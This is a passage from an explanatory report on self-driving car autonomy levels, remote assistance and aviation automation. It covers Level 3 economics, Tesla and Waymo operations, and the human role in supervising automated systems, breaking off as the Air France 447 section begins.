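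The narrow operating domain did not make the equipment much cheaper, because even in a slow traffic jam the car has to monitor the road itself. S&P Global lists lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras, powerful computers and even weather data among the requirements. The car also needs backup steering, braking and power. The maker pays for all of this in every equipped car, even though on many days the car never meets a suitable traffic jam.

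A high price and few usable hours kept sales low, so the cost of development and safety testing was spread over few cars. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a workable business model appeared.

The last part of the problem was competition from systems at a lower autonomy level. BMW charges €1,450 for an assistant in its iX3 that allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches the road. Because the driver remains responsible, the maker can omit some of the costly hardware and offer the feature more widely. electrive reports that BMW's approval covers 60 countries. Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn* describes Mercedes' plan to let drivers take their hands off the wheel at the same speed. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free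 Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven expects the American version to reach selected Californian owners in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027.

Audi cited the missing legal framework, which explains the delay up to 2020 but not the withdrawals of 2026. By then German law had allowed Level 3 for years, and the two companies that had gone through the approval process dropped Level 3 anyway.

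Robotaxi companies are also responsible for their vehicles' driving, buy expensive sensors and work within a limited operating domain, but these constraints are easier for them to manage for two reasons. A taxi confined to one city still fully serves someone travelling within that city, whereas a private car that drives itself only in motorway jams leaves its owner to drive the rest of the way. A driverless taxi also saves a driver's wages and can work most of the day. Neolix's executive president, Will Zhao, made this argument about delivery vans, telling Ang that a human driver works eight hours and a robot could in theory work 24. A Level 3 car saves no wages, because someone who can drive must stay in the driver's seat, and a private car is parked most of the time.

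This would explain why Level 4 spread first, even though the system has to handle every failure itself. It doesn't show that robotaxis make money. Waymo is expanding with borrowed money, and Hubbard calculates that its cars drove 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter without a passenger.

### The price of an hour without watching the road

A simple calculation shows how much the operating domain matters to a buyer. S&P Global puts the price of a Level 3 system at €6,000 to €7,000. The calculation assumes three years of use, because Mercedes sold its version in Germany as a three-year package, and a commuter who drives to work 220 days a year and spends an hour of each working day on the motorway. The result depends on how much of that hour the system can handle.

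| Assumed use of Level 3 | Hours in three years | Cost per hour at €6,000 | Cost per hour at €7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes a week in slow traffic | 52 | €115 | €135 |
| 15 minutes each working day in slow traffic | 165 | €36 | €42 |
| 45 minutes each working day in slow traffic | 495 | €12 | €14 |
| The full hour each working day, with a system that works at 130 km/h | 660 | €9 | €11 |

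A commuter with 15 minutes of slow traffic a day pays about €40 for each hour of reading e-mail. That hour is worth less than an hour of free time, because the driver must stay ready to take over and has to stop reading after five minutes if the jam clears. BMW's option was a one-off purchase, so a buyer who kept the car for eight years would pay about €14 an hour on the same assumptions, but few first buyers of a luxury saloon keep it that long.

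The €1,450 supervised assistant would work for the whole hour on the motorway and cost about €2.20 an hour over the same three years. It offers less, since the driver can rest their hands but must stay attentive, yet buyers evidently preferred it at that price.

The bottom row of the table supports the defenders of Level 3. Raising the system's speed limit to 130 km/h cuts the typical commuter's cost per hour to a quarter, at the same price. Someone who valued an hour of reading at €15 would refuse the slow system and buy the fast one. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the faster system would cost no more and work in all weather. A faster car has to detect hazards from further away, and its maker is responsible for more serious crashes. Still, the calculation suggests that buyers may have rejected traffic-jam pilots rather than Level 3 itself.

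### The case for Level 3 as a necessary step

The most developed defence of the assumption that the levels arrive in order comes from China. In June 2026 Zheng Yali, deputy secretary-general of SAE-China, the country's society of automotive engineers, said Level 3 was necessary for selling self-driving private cars in large numbers. Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026) reports that Huawei argues carmakers cannot skip Level 3, while the carmaker XPENG and DeepRoute want to go directly to Level 4.

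Zheng conceded that robotaxis, delivery vans and vehicles in mines and ports can bypass Level 3. The claim therefore covers only private cars, and their launch dates fit it. Private buyers could get Level 1 first, then Level 2, then Level 3, and no large carmaker yet sells them a car that drives itself on ordinary roads without ever needing a person to take over. Waymo's record does not contradict this narrower claim.

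Zheng's reasons were that Level 3 cars would collect data on rare situations for training and testing Level 4 systems, that lawmakers would gain experience with manufacturers' liability, and that drivers would gradually get used to giving up control.

The argument about data is the weakest, at least for the Level 3 systems sold so far. A small number of cars that drive themselves only in slow motorway traffic will record few of the rare events that matter in a city. Supervised cars are far more numerous and cover more kinds of road, and robotaxis already record what happens when nobody in the vehicle is watching. Level 3 cars would add distinct data only if makers sold many of them with a wide operating domain.

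The legal argument is better. A privately owned car raises questions that a taxi fleet avoids, such as who is to blame when the owner has neglected a dirty sensor or postponed a software update. Chinese pilot rules from September 2025 already make carmakers liable for accidents while a Level 3 system is active. But a legislature could settle these questions directly for private Level 4 cars, so going through Level 3 first would help settle them but isn't necessary.

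Zheng's argument about drivers' habits is plausible but untested. Californians took more than 1.5 million driverless rides in a month without having owned Level 3 cars first. But sitting in the back of a driverless taxi may be easier to accept than handing over control of one's own car at 130 km/h with children on board.

Chinese regulators and carmakers are acting as if Zheng were right. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 electric models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, for trials on selected roads in Chongqing and Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen entame des essais routiers de conduite autonome de niveau 3* (2026). BYD, SAIC, Li Auto and NIO are also testing Level 3 systems. In October 2026 Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 on public roads in Hefei. The ministry is working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global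 Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen aims to deliver the feature in the second half of 2027, according to China Daily's *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027* (2026).

Although these permits are good evidence of the makers' intentions, they are a weak guide to what customers will buy. Stellantis also had a system that it called ready. Chinese buyers may be keener than German ones, particularly if local suppliers can make the sensors cheaply. But S&P Global notes that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both levels, which would remove part of what European buyers were paying for.

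Mercedes offers the best engineering evidence that one level can build on another. The company told WardsAuto that its new supervised (Level 2) system is the foundation for a later Level 3 system, which it is developing for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). The sensors and central computer are meant to carry over, and the main additions would be backup systems for steering, braking and power. If that works, Level 2 will have supplied much of what Level 3 needs, as European planners expected in the 2010s. But Mercedes is working on Level 4 at the same time, and has already begun road trials in Abu Dhabi of a robotaxi based on the S-Class.

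Tesla, by contrast, plans to bring the software in its robotaxis to customers' cars. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2026 that this would happen "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). There is reason to be cautious about the date, because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and it did not. The plan also excludes many existing customers. Cars with the older Hardware 3 computer cannot move beyond Level 2 on that hardware, because it cannot run the unsupervised system their owners paid for.

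### Results by 2028 that would support each side

Zheng's claim now concerns only private cars, so it doesn't depend on whether Waymo meets its target of 20,000 taxis. Testing it requires evidence from privately owned cars, and the announced plans should provide some by the end of 2028.

Zheng's position would be stronger if several carmakers were selling Level 3 at motorway speeds and buyers were paying for it, with say 100,000 cars or more in regular use. That would show that the first systems failed because of their narrow operating domain. Showing that Level 3 is necessary would also require the first Level 4 private cars to come from companies with Level 3 experience, and companies that tried to skip Level 3 to fail or turn back.

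If a maker that had never sold Level 3 began selling a private car whose owner may sleep on an ordinary motorway journey, even in only one country, that would refute the claim that Level 3 is "necessary". Tesla and XPENG are the obvious candidates. Sales in the hundreds, though, would be little evidence about the mass market that Zheng had in mind. S&P Global's forecast for 2026 to 2030 supports neither side. It expects supervised systems, whose drivers must still watch the road, to become the mainstream and Level 3 to remain a smaller and slower-growing niche.

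"Unsupervised" does not correspond to a level, so if Tesla's launch comes, the owner's manual and liability terms will be better evidence of the car's level than the product's name. If the car relies on its owner for fallback, it is Level 3 and Tesla will have followed the order. Otherwise, it is Level 4 and Tesla will have skipped Level 3.

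## Whether a system has a single level

In late 2026, Americans could buy Level 2 cars from many makers or hail Level 4 taxis in more than a dozen cities, but Mercedes had withdrawn the country's only Level 3 feature. Averaging the two would put the industry at Level 3, even though almost no cars on the road operated at that level. A single company can also work at more than one level. Tesla sells supervised driving and runs driverless taxis, using related software and sometimes the same model of car.

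### Tesla's two products

Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, uses Tesla's supervised system in a 2026 Model Y. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a trip through San Francisco on which the car followed neighbourhood streets, passed a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked at the top. Hashimi estimates that he relies on the system about 95% of the time. Even if his guess is exactly right, the car is still Level 2, because he has to watch the road throughout and a cabin camera checks that he does.

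In the United States, Tesla sells this system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month. In Europe, the company now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany's transport ministry had objected that the old name was misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that little else changed on the German sales page.

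In Austin, passengers can ride in a Tesla Model Y with nobody at the wheel. Tesla described this service in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely. His office published all seven replies, including those from Aurora (2026), Tesla and Waymo. In its letter, Tesla calls the taxi's software an "automated driving system", a term SAE reserves for Level 3 and above.

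Tesla's Robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with company monitors in the cars. In August 2026, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. By 3 November, Tesla offered rides without a monitor in seven cities, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026): Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counted eight by including California, which suggests that the cars there still carry a person.

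Each service has a boundary. Fort Worth's encloses about 375 square kilometres, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026). A large area does not imply a large fleet. Tesla had 34 cars to cover its enlarged Houston zone in October, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026).

Tesla's mileage figures are harder to interpret because the company does not always separate supervised from driverless trips. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles (16 million kilometres), but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included supervised trips. The taxis had driven about 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*,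 put their best week up to late October at about 900,000 kilometres. Nine weeks at that rate would bring the total to only about 11 million kilometres. Either the fleet grew very quickly in November, which is possible, or Tesla included supervised kilometres.

Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, operates at Level 4 in the company's Austin fleet. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that private buyers may receive one by the end of 2026 but will not yet be able to use it. The same car would have no feature that a private owner could switch on, and the owner could not drive it by hand.

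### Same behaviour, different numbers

Hashimi's car and an Austin taxi could make the same left turn at the same speed and still have different levels, because a system's level depends on the roles its maker designed for. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the 2016 US federal guidance told manufacturers to determine their own systems' levels, and that NHTSA would review the result and advise them if it disagreed.

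The maker's choice determines how reliable the software has to be. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake then gets through every million kilometres. Without the driver, the software would have to be a hundred times more reliable to give the same result. A passenger who took a dozen rides in each car would probably not notice the difference.

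Waymo has this gap in mind when it calls the attempt to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's driverless rides are evidence against the strongest version of that view. But Tesla chose the areas where its taxis run, so the rides don't show that the software could drive unsupervised everywhere Tesla sells it.

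### Level 2+

Level 2 covers both Hashimi's car and a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance on a motorway. Carmakers used the informal label "Level 2+" to advertise the difference.

Another reason for the Level 2+ label, according to analysts at S&P Global Mobility, is that the SAE standard is vague about the move from Level 2 to Level 3, particularly about when a Level 3 system must hand over to the driver in an emergency. The industry found this so difficult that it adopted Level 2+ as "a destination in itself". Chinese makers have been especially quick to extend Level 2+ to new kinds of trip.

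Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, objected to the term "Level 2+" in posts quoted by The Next Web (2021). She pointed out that no central source defines it, so a reader could take it to mean "Level 2 and higher" or an advanced form of Level 2. Her objection is sound, but the plus sign is meant to convey where the system works and which manoeuvres it can perform. Buyers want to know both, and the level number omits them. Without an agreed definition, however, two cars sold as Level 2+ may have nothing in common except that their drivers must watch the road.

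### How remote assistance works

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request. An agent with the right certification takes the request from a shared queue, looks at the scene and returns a piece of information or a suggested path. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect and can refuse or delay it. In one example from Waymo, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the queue. Waymo states in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

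Delay matters far more in remote driving, where the employee steers the vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those in the Philippines. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres between sending an image and receiving a command based on it, not counting the person's reaction time. A remote assistant can work with this delay because the car keeps driving itself in the meantime.

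The companies differ in how much control they give their staff over a vehicle. Aurora does not let its staff drive its trucks, and a truck that gets no answer pulls over. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and may then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

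Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, classed a vehicle that depends on a remote driver as Level 3. Whether Tesla's arrangement lowers the level of its taxis depends on what the car has done before the employee steps in. If it has brought itself to a safe stop, it has completed the fallback, and the employee is only moving a stationary car out of the way, as a recovery driver would. If the car needs the employee to get it out of danger, it is not Level 4. A blogger who writes as Motorhead (2026) found five interventions by remote operators in recent US crash reports and questioned Tesla's Level 4 claim on that basis in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Judging the claim also requires knowing what each car was doing when the operator stepped in.

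In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a little over 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio overstates the workload, since many of the vehicles are parked or charging. The fleet was driving about 6.4 million kilometres a week. At an assumed average speed of 30 km/h, roughly 1,270 cars would be moving at any moment, or 18 per agent. On that estimate, agents could attend to each moving car at most about 6% of the time, and probably much less, because they also spend time waiting for requests.

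The actual share remains unknown because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo also withheld its exact staffing ratios as confidential. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concludes that the companies' claims of autonomy are in doubt. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a car may request advice it doesn't need. But the companies' assurance to the senator that their systems would reject dangerous advice has failed at least once. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

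### Moving the safety driver

Suppose a company is developing a driverless taxi and moves its safety driver further away in stages. J3016 assigns a test vehicle the level of the product the company intends to build, so having a test driver does not lower the level. The level would be different if the finished design relied on that person.

| Where the person is | Level if the finished taxi will need nobody | Level if the design relies on this person | What the person can do |
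|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | 4 | 2 | See the road directly, steer and brake |
| Passenger seat, with a stop button | 4 | 2 | See the road, but only stop the car |
| Following car, with a remote stop switch | 4 | 2 | See the taxi, but little of what is in front of it |
| Desk, watching one taxi by video | 4 | 2 | See what the cameras show, after a delay |
| Desk, watching forty taxis | 4 | 2 or 3 | Look at each for 1.5 seconds a minute, unless one calls for help |

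In the second column the level never changes, although the person loses the steering wheel, then the view from the car, and finally the time to watch each taxi. The last step makes the biggest difference, although moving the person out of the car attracts the most attention. Someone watching one taxi can still notice an error that the taxi has missed, but someone watching forty would notice it only by luck, so each taxi has to recognise its own difficulties and ask for help. If the design expects the person to spot errors unprompted, the system is still Level 2 on paper, though nobody could do the job. If the taxi gives a warning and relies on the person to take over, the system is Level 3.

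Tesla told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, although monitors rode in its cars for much of the following year. Under SAE's rule, a Level 4 design remains Level 4 with a monitor aboard, but a passenger might reasonably have taken "fully autonomous" to mean that there was no monitor.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has proposed a classification that would separate the early stages from the last. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) summarises his four categories as driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. The vehicle testing category is for a vehicle that may behave dangerously and has a trained safety driver to prevent harm. Under his scheme the taxi would change category when the company stopped relying on the safety driver,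 which is what other road users would want to know.

### Comparing a narrow system with a broad one

In a hypothetical comparison, one private car has a system that drives alone on 2% of roads and does nothing elsewhere, so it is Level 4. Another has a system that works on 95% of roads, but the driver must watch it on all of them, so it is Level 2. Each owner drives 400 hours a year. How many of those hours the Level 4 system drives depends on which roads it covers, because a small share of the network can carry a large share of the traffic.

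| Hours a year | Level 4, roads with 2% of the driving | Level 4, roads with 25% of the driving | Level 2, roads with 95% of the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| System drives | 8 | 100 | 380 |
| Person may ignore the road | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Person drives unaided | 392 | 300 | 20 |

An owner who wants to read would choose the Level 4 system, even for eight hours. Someone who finds steering in traffic tiring would strongly prefer the Level 2 system. A blind person could use only the Level 4 system, and only for trips that begin and end on its roads. It might be very useful to a blind resident if those roads form one district, but useless if they are scattered stretches of motorway, because the resident could not drive the rest of the trip.

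A higher level doesn't always mean a safer system either. Suppose the Level 4 system makes a dangerous mistake every 500,000 kilometres, with nobody to catch it, and the Level 2 system makes one every 10,000. If the Level 2 driver catches 99% of the mistakes, one gets through every million kilometres, and the Level 2 car is twice as safe per kilometre. If the driver catches 90%, one gets through every 100,000 kilometres, and the Level 2 car is five times as dangerous. Which system is safer depends on how well the driver supervises, which neither level specifies.

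In a presentation on NHTSA's website, SAE International stated that levels apply "independent of operational design domain restrictions", so a system's level is not meant to reflect the size of its operating domain. The level can therefore rank the two systems by what the person must do while the system is on, but not by usefulness, reach or safety.

### Reporting more than the level

One remedy is to publish several facts together. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, keep the SAE level as a statement of who is responsible and add a short description of the operating domain. The description has fields for the country, other road users, road type, weather and light, top speed, and any special conditions. They end with a readiness score from 1 to 9, adapted from a scale used by NASA. A system that scores 6 has run in a real vehicle with a safety driver,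 and a system that scores 9 is in commercial use without a safety driver.

In words, their entry for Waymo in San Francisco is Level 4 with readiness 9. Its listed conditions are the United States, San Francisco only, all road users, motorways and city streets, day and night, dry or wet weather without frost, and speeds below 60 km/h. Mercedes' traffic-jam system is Level 3, also with readiness 9. Its conditions are Germany and the United States, all road users, motorways without roadworks, dry daylight, speeds below 60 km/h, a vehicle ahead and no glare. A driverless motorway lorry, still in trials, is Level 4 with readiness 6. These entries include differences in operating conditions and readiness that the levels alone leave out.

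By filling in the fields, Betz and colleagues also realised that a Level 4 system for the motorway alone makes little sense. A car with a sleeping passenger has to be able to leave the carriageway and park, so the system needs to handle exits and service areas too.

They accept that experts may disagree about an entry and that the fields are coarse and cannot yet separate light rain from heavy. The top step of the readiness score requires use "without safety driver", which fits a supervised system badly because the customer always does that job. A high score also does not mean that a product will last. Mercedes' system scored 9 in 2024, and the company dropped it two years later.

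Other proposals replace the level instead of adding to it. Mobileye, the camera supplier, asks four separate questions: whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether hands must be on the wheel, whether the car needs a driver, and whether it must be able to stop safely by itself. Most buyers would understand these more easily than a number, but Betz and colleagues note that the scheme leaves out the operating domain and readiness.

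Some critics would rather enforce the existing levels more strictly. An article in The Next Web argued for this and against letting carmakers use terms such as "Level 2 plus" or "Level 2.5", although it ended by calling for a fresh start. The case for strictness is stronger than that ending suggests. Levels apply to features, so a carmaker that followed the terminology closely would never advertise "a Level 4 car" without saying where it works. Tesla would have to list two features, each with its own level and operating domain, which would remove the apparent contradiction between its products.

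Applying the levels strictly would not show whether a feature is still in testing, which is the best argument for the readiness score. Neither approach records how much remote help a vehicle needs. The operators could publish that figure but have so far declined to.

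## What people do when automation performs most of the task

Computers have controlled airliners for most of a typical flight for decades, but every large passenger jet still flies with at least two pilots. This record can be used to check the assumption that people do the work an autonomy level leaves them and stop being involved as levels rise.

### The automation on an airliner

Three systems share the routine flying. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a speed. The flight management system stores the route and calculates the path and speeds for the other two to follow. Pilots enter the route, check it and change it when the weather or a controller requires it. Hammond writes in *Autopilot*, an article for the British pilots' union BALPA, that the computers "only do what we tell them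 to do". Of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, acting is highly automated on an airliner and deciding much less so.

The share of a flight that pilots fly by hand depends on the flight's length. According to Fly Away Simulation, a flight-simulator site, pilots take off by hand, the autopilot usually handles the climb, cruise and early descent, and a pilot usually makes the landing. Ten minutes of hand-flying is a sixth of a one-hour flight but less than 2% of a ten-hour one.

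Aviation's numbered landing categories set how low an aircraft may descend on radio guidance before the pilot must either see the runway or give up the approach. The limit is normally 200 feet (60 metres) above the runway in Category I and 100 feet in Category II, while Category III has a lower limit or none. The aircraft, the airport's equipment and the crew's training must all qualify. The categories are easy to mistake for autonomy levels, but they don't specify whether the pilot or the autopilot lands the aircraft. A crew can let the autopilot land on a clear day, and some airlines' pilots land by hand in Category III fog, following guidance on a transparent display in front of the windscreen.

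A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965. Sixty years later, pilots still land by hand almost every time. Hammond says fewer than 1% of landings are automatic, and the European Commission's *Few aeroplanes land automatically but new systems could make this the norm* gives about 1% "by some estimates". Neither supplies data, so the figure is rough.

The reasons are mostly airport equipment, weather, traffic and crew workload, rather than the autopilot's ability to land. Heikki Deschacht, who leads a project on camera-guided landing, told the Commission's magazine that only 60% of the airports served by Airbus aircraft have the necessary radio guidance, and that some of those installations are not good enough for automatic landing. Strong crosswinds also rule it out. Controllers have to leave bigger gaps between aircraft for automatic landings, which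 slows the airport down. Crews gain little from automatic landing except in fog, and Hammond adds that it is often more work than landing manually because they have to set it up and watch it closely.

### Europe's AI levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a level scheme for AI systems, which does not cover conventional autopilots. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (EASA, 2023) set out the following timetable for the levels.

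| AI level | Division of work | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI assists a person, who decides | First approvals in 2025 |
| 2 | AI and a person work as a team, with AI taking some decisions under oversight | Around 2035 |
| 3A | AI operates while a person supervises | From about 2035 |
| 3B | AI operates without human oversight | By 2050, with full autonomy probably later |

EASA's example for 2035 was an airliner with a single pilot. EASA called the date "not a formal target but rather a prediction", based on what the large aviation companies expected. It had noticed drone makers trying to reach the last step quickly, but it was sure that in commercial air transport "a stepped approach will be observed". EASA therefore also assumed that automation would advance through the levels in order, but only in commercial air transport.

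EASA planned to consult on guidance for Level 3 in 2025 but did so in June 2026, roughly a year late. The draft covers operations in which the person is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on those rules.

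The agency has also become more explicit about the human role. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the job they expect a person to do is realistic both in normal operation and when things go wrong, which can't be determined from EASA's level definitions.

### From three crew members to two

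Automation has removed people from the cockpit before. Jets such as the Boeing 727 and the early 747 carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. As computers took over that work and showed faults directly to the pilots, manufacturers designed cockpits for two. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that a crew of two could fly the new generation of airliners safely. The Boeing 767 entered service without a flight engineer in 1982, as did the 747-400 in 1989.

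The number of pilots on an airliner has stayed at two since 1989, though the trend at the time made it reasonable to expect a drop to one within about twenty years. European rules require two pilots on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and on every turbojet, and allow one only on certain turboprops.

On long flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turns, because the law limits how long a pilot may work. The flights on which the autopilot does the largest share of the flying therefore carry the most pilots, which is the opposite of what someone would forecast from autonomy levels.

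### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Those extra pilots are expensive, and manufacturers have looked for ways to do without them. The president of a US pilots' union, who opposes the idea, wrote in Fortune (2024) that Airbus and Dassault were pursuing designs that would let one pilot fly a commercial aircraft. In the more modest version, two pilots are aboard and both are at the controls for take-off and landing, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps.

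EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to find out whether the proposal would be as safe as current practice, in which two pilots stay in the cockpit. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a survey, reviews of earlier research and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

Pilots already do some solo flying. One pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend the solo period to between two and two and a half hours. The autopilot would have to be working throughout, and no bad weather could be expected. The pilot flying would call the other back if the workload became too high.

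The other pilot may have been asleep, and earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner at 900 km/h covers about 525 kilometres. In their own simulator trial, the researchers found no effect of grogginess on crew performance, but the trial had few participants. Most pilots in another trial had difficulty keeping to the waiting period in an emergency, and several called a fixed period unrealistic. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after one member had been away.

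A second pilot is also the quickest to detect that the other is sick. In a simulation study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors do worse, particularly when the pilot is confused rather than unconscious. Software that looks for illogical commands can't detect a problem during a long cruise if the pilot gives no commands.

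The researchers also found no substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot reviews what the other does. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew caught the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Pilots flying alone also reported boredom throughout, and they couldn't leave their seats, although healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

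Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They also expected airlines to save little unless regulators relaxed the limits on working hours. Flying with one pilot would require more automation than flying with two, because the new equipment would have to replace the second pilot as well as help with the controls.

EASA accepted the result for current cockpit designs, within the limits of the research. It will now focus on a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload. It wants evidence that the technology helps on ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone uses it to justify a smaller crew. Airliners now seem unlikely to fly with a single pilot by 2035.

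### Aircraft that land without a pilot

Automation has gone further in small aircraft. In May 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved Garmin's Autoland for a single-engine Piper. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

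Garmin's Emergency Autoland system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air that had left Aspen, Colorado (Sweeney and Ali, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, ABC News, 2025). According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the system switched itself on. It told air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly. They were surrounded by ice and mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, so they left the system on and watched it, ready to take over.

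Garmin built Autoland for aircraft with no pilot able to fly, but in its first emergency, two pilots who could fly supervised it. They had a good reason to do so, though a classification based on design intent would not have included any role for them.

China's aviation regulator approved the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric passenger drone, on 13 October 2023, according to AIN's *China Issues the World's First eVTOL Aircraft Type Certificate to EHang's EH216-S* (2023). The Economist's *China approves the world's first flying taxi* reported that the approval covered flight without a pilot on board. AIN wrote that commercial passenger flights could now start.

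Full commercial service has been slow to follow certification. A joint venture in Hefei received an operating certificate in 2025, and by September 2026 EHang counted more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) still described full commercial service as yet to come. The same month, Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* (2026) described an "indefinite regulatory stall at home". Like Waymo, EHang went straight to a vehicle with nobody at the controls, and it kept the trips small. But certification was a poor predictor of when the public would use the aircraft.

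### Bainbridge's ironies

When automation does most of a job, the part left to a person can be harder than the whole job was before. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants.

Designers who think of people as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not automate, and these tasks may not fit together into a sensible job. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

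Watching an automated system is difficult because people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is difficult because manual skill fades without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the process needs time to work out its state. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before and have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom require intervention, might need the most spending on training.

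Her paper argued from earlier research, but experiments soon supported what it said about monitoring. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers use a simple flight simulation in which they simultaneously steered a cursor by hand, managed fuel, and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about 33% of its failures. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about 82%. When people had only the engine gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. The volunteers were able to see the failures, but had stopped looking because they trusted the system and had other work to do.

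In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman later studied a system that failed only once, which is closer to how good automation behaves. Volunteers were more likely to miss the failure if they had several tasks or if it came late in the session. Airline pilots, unlike these laboratory volunteers, have years of training and a colleague beside them. But a real autopilot may go years without a serious failure, so a pilot has far less reason to expect one.

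### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the sequence of events almost second by second.

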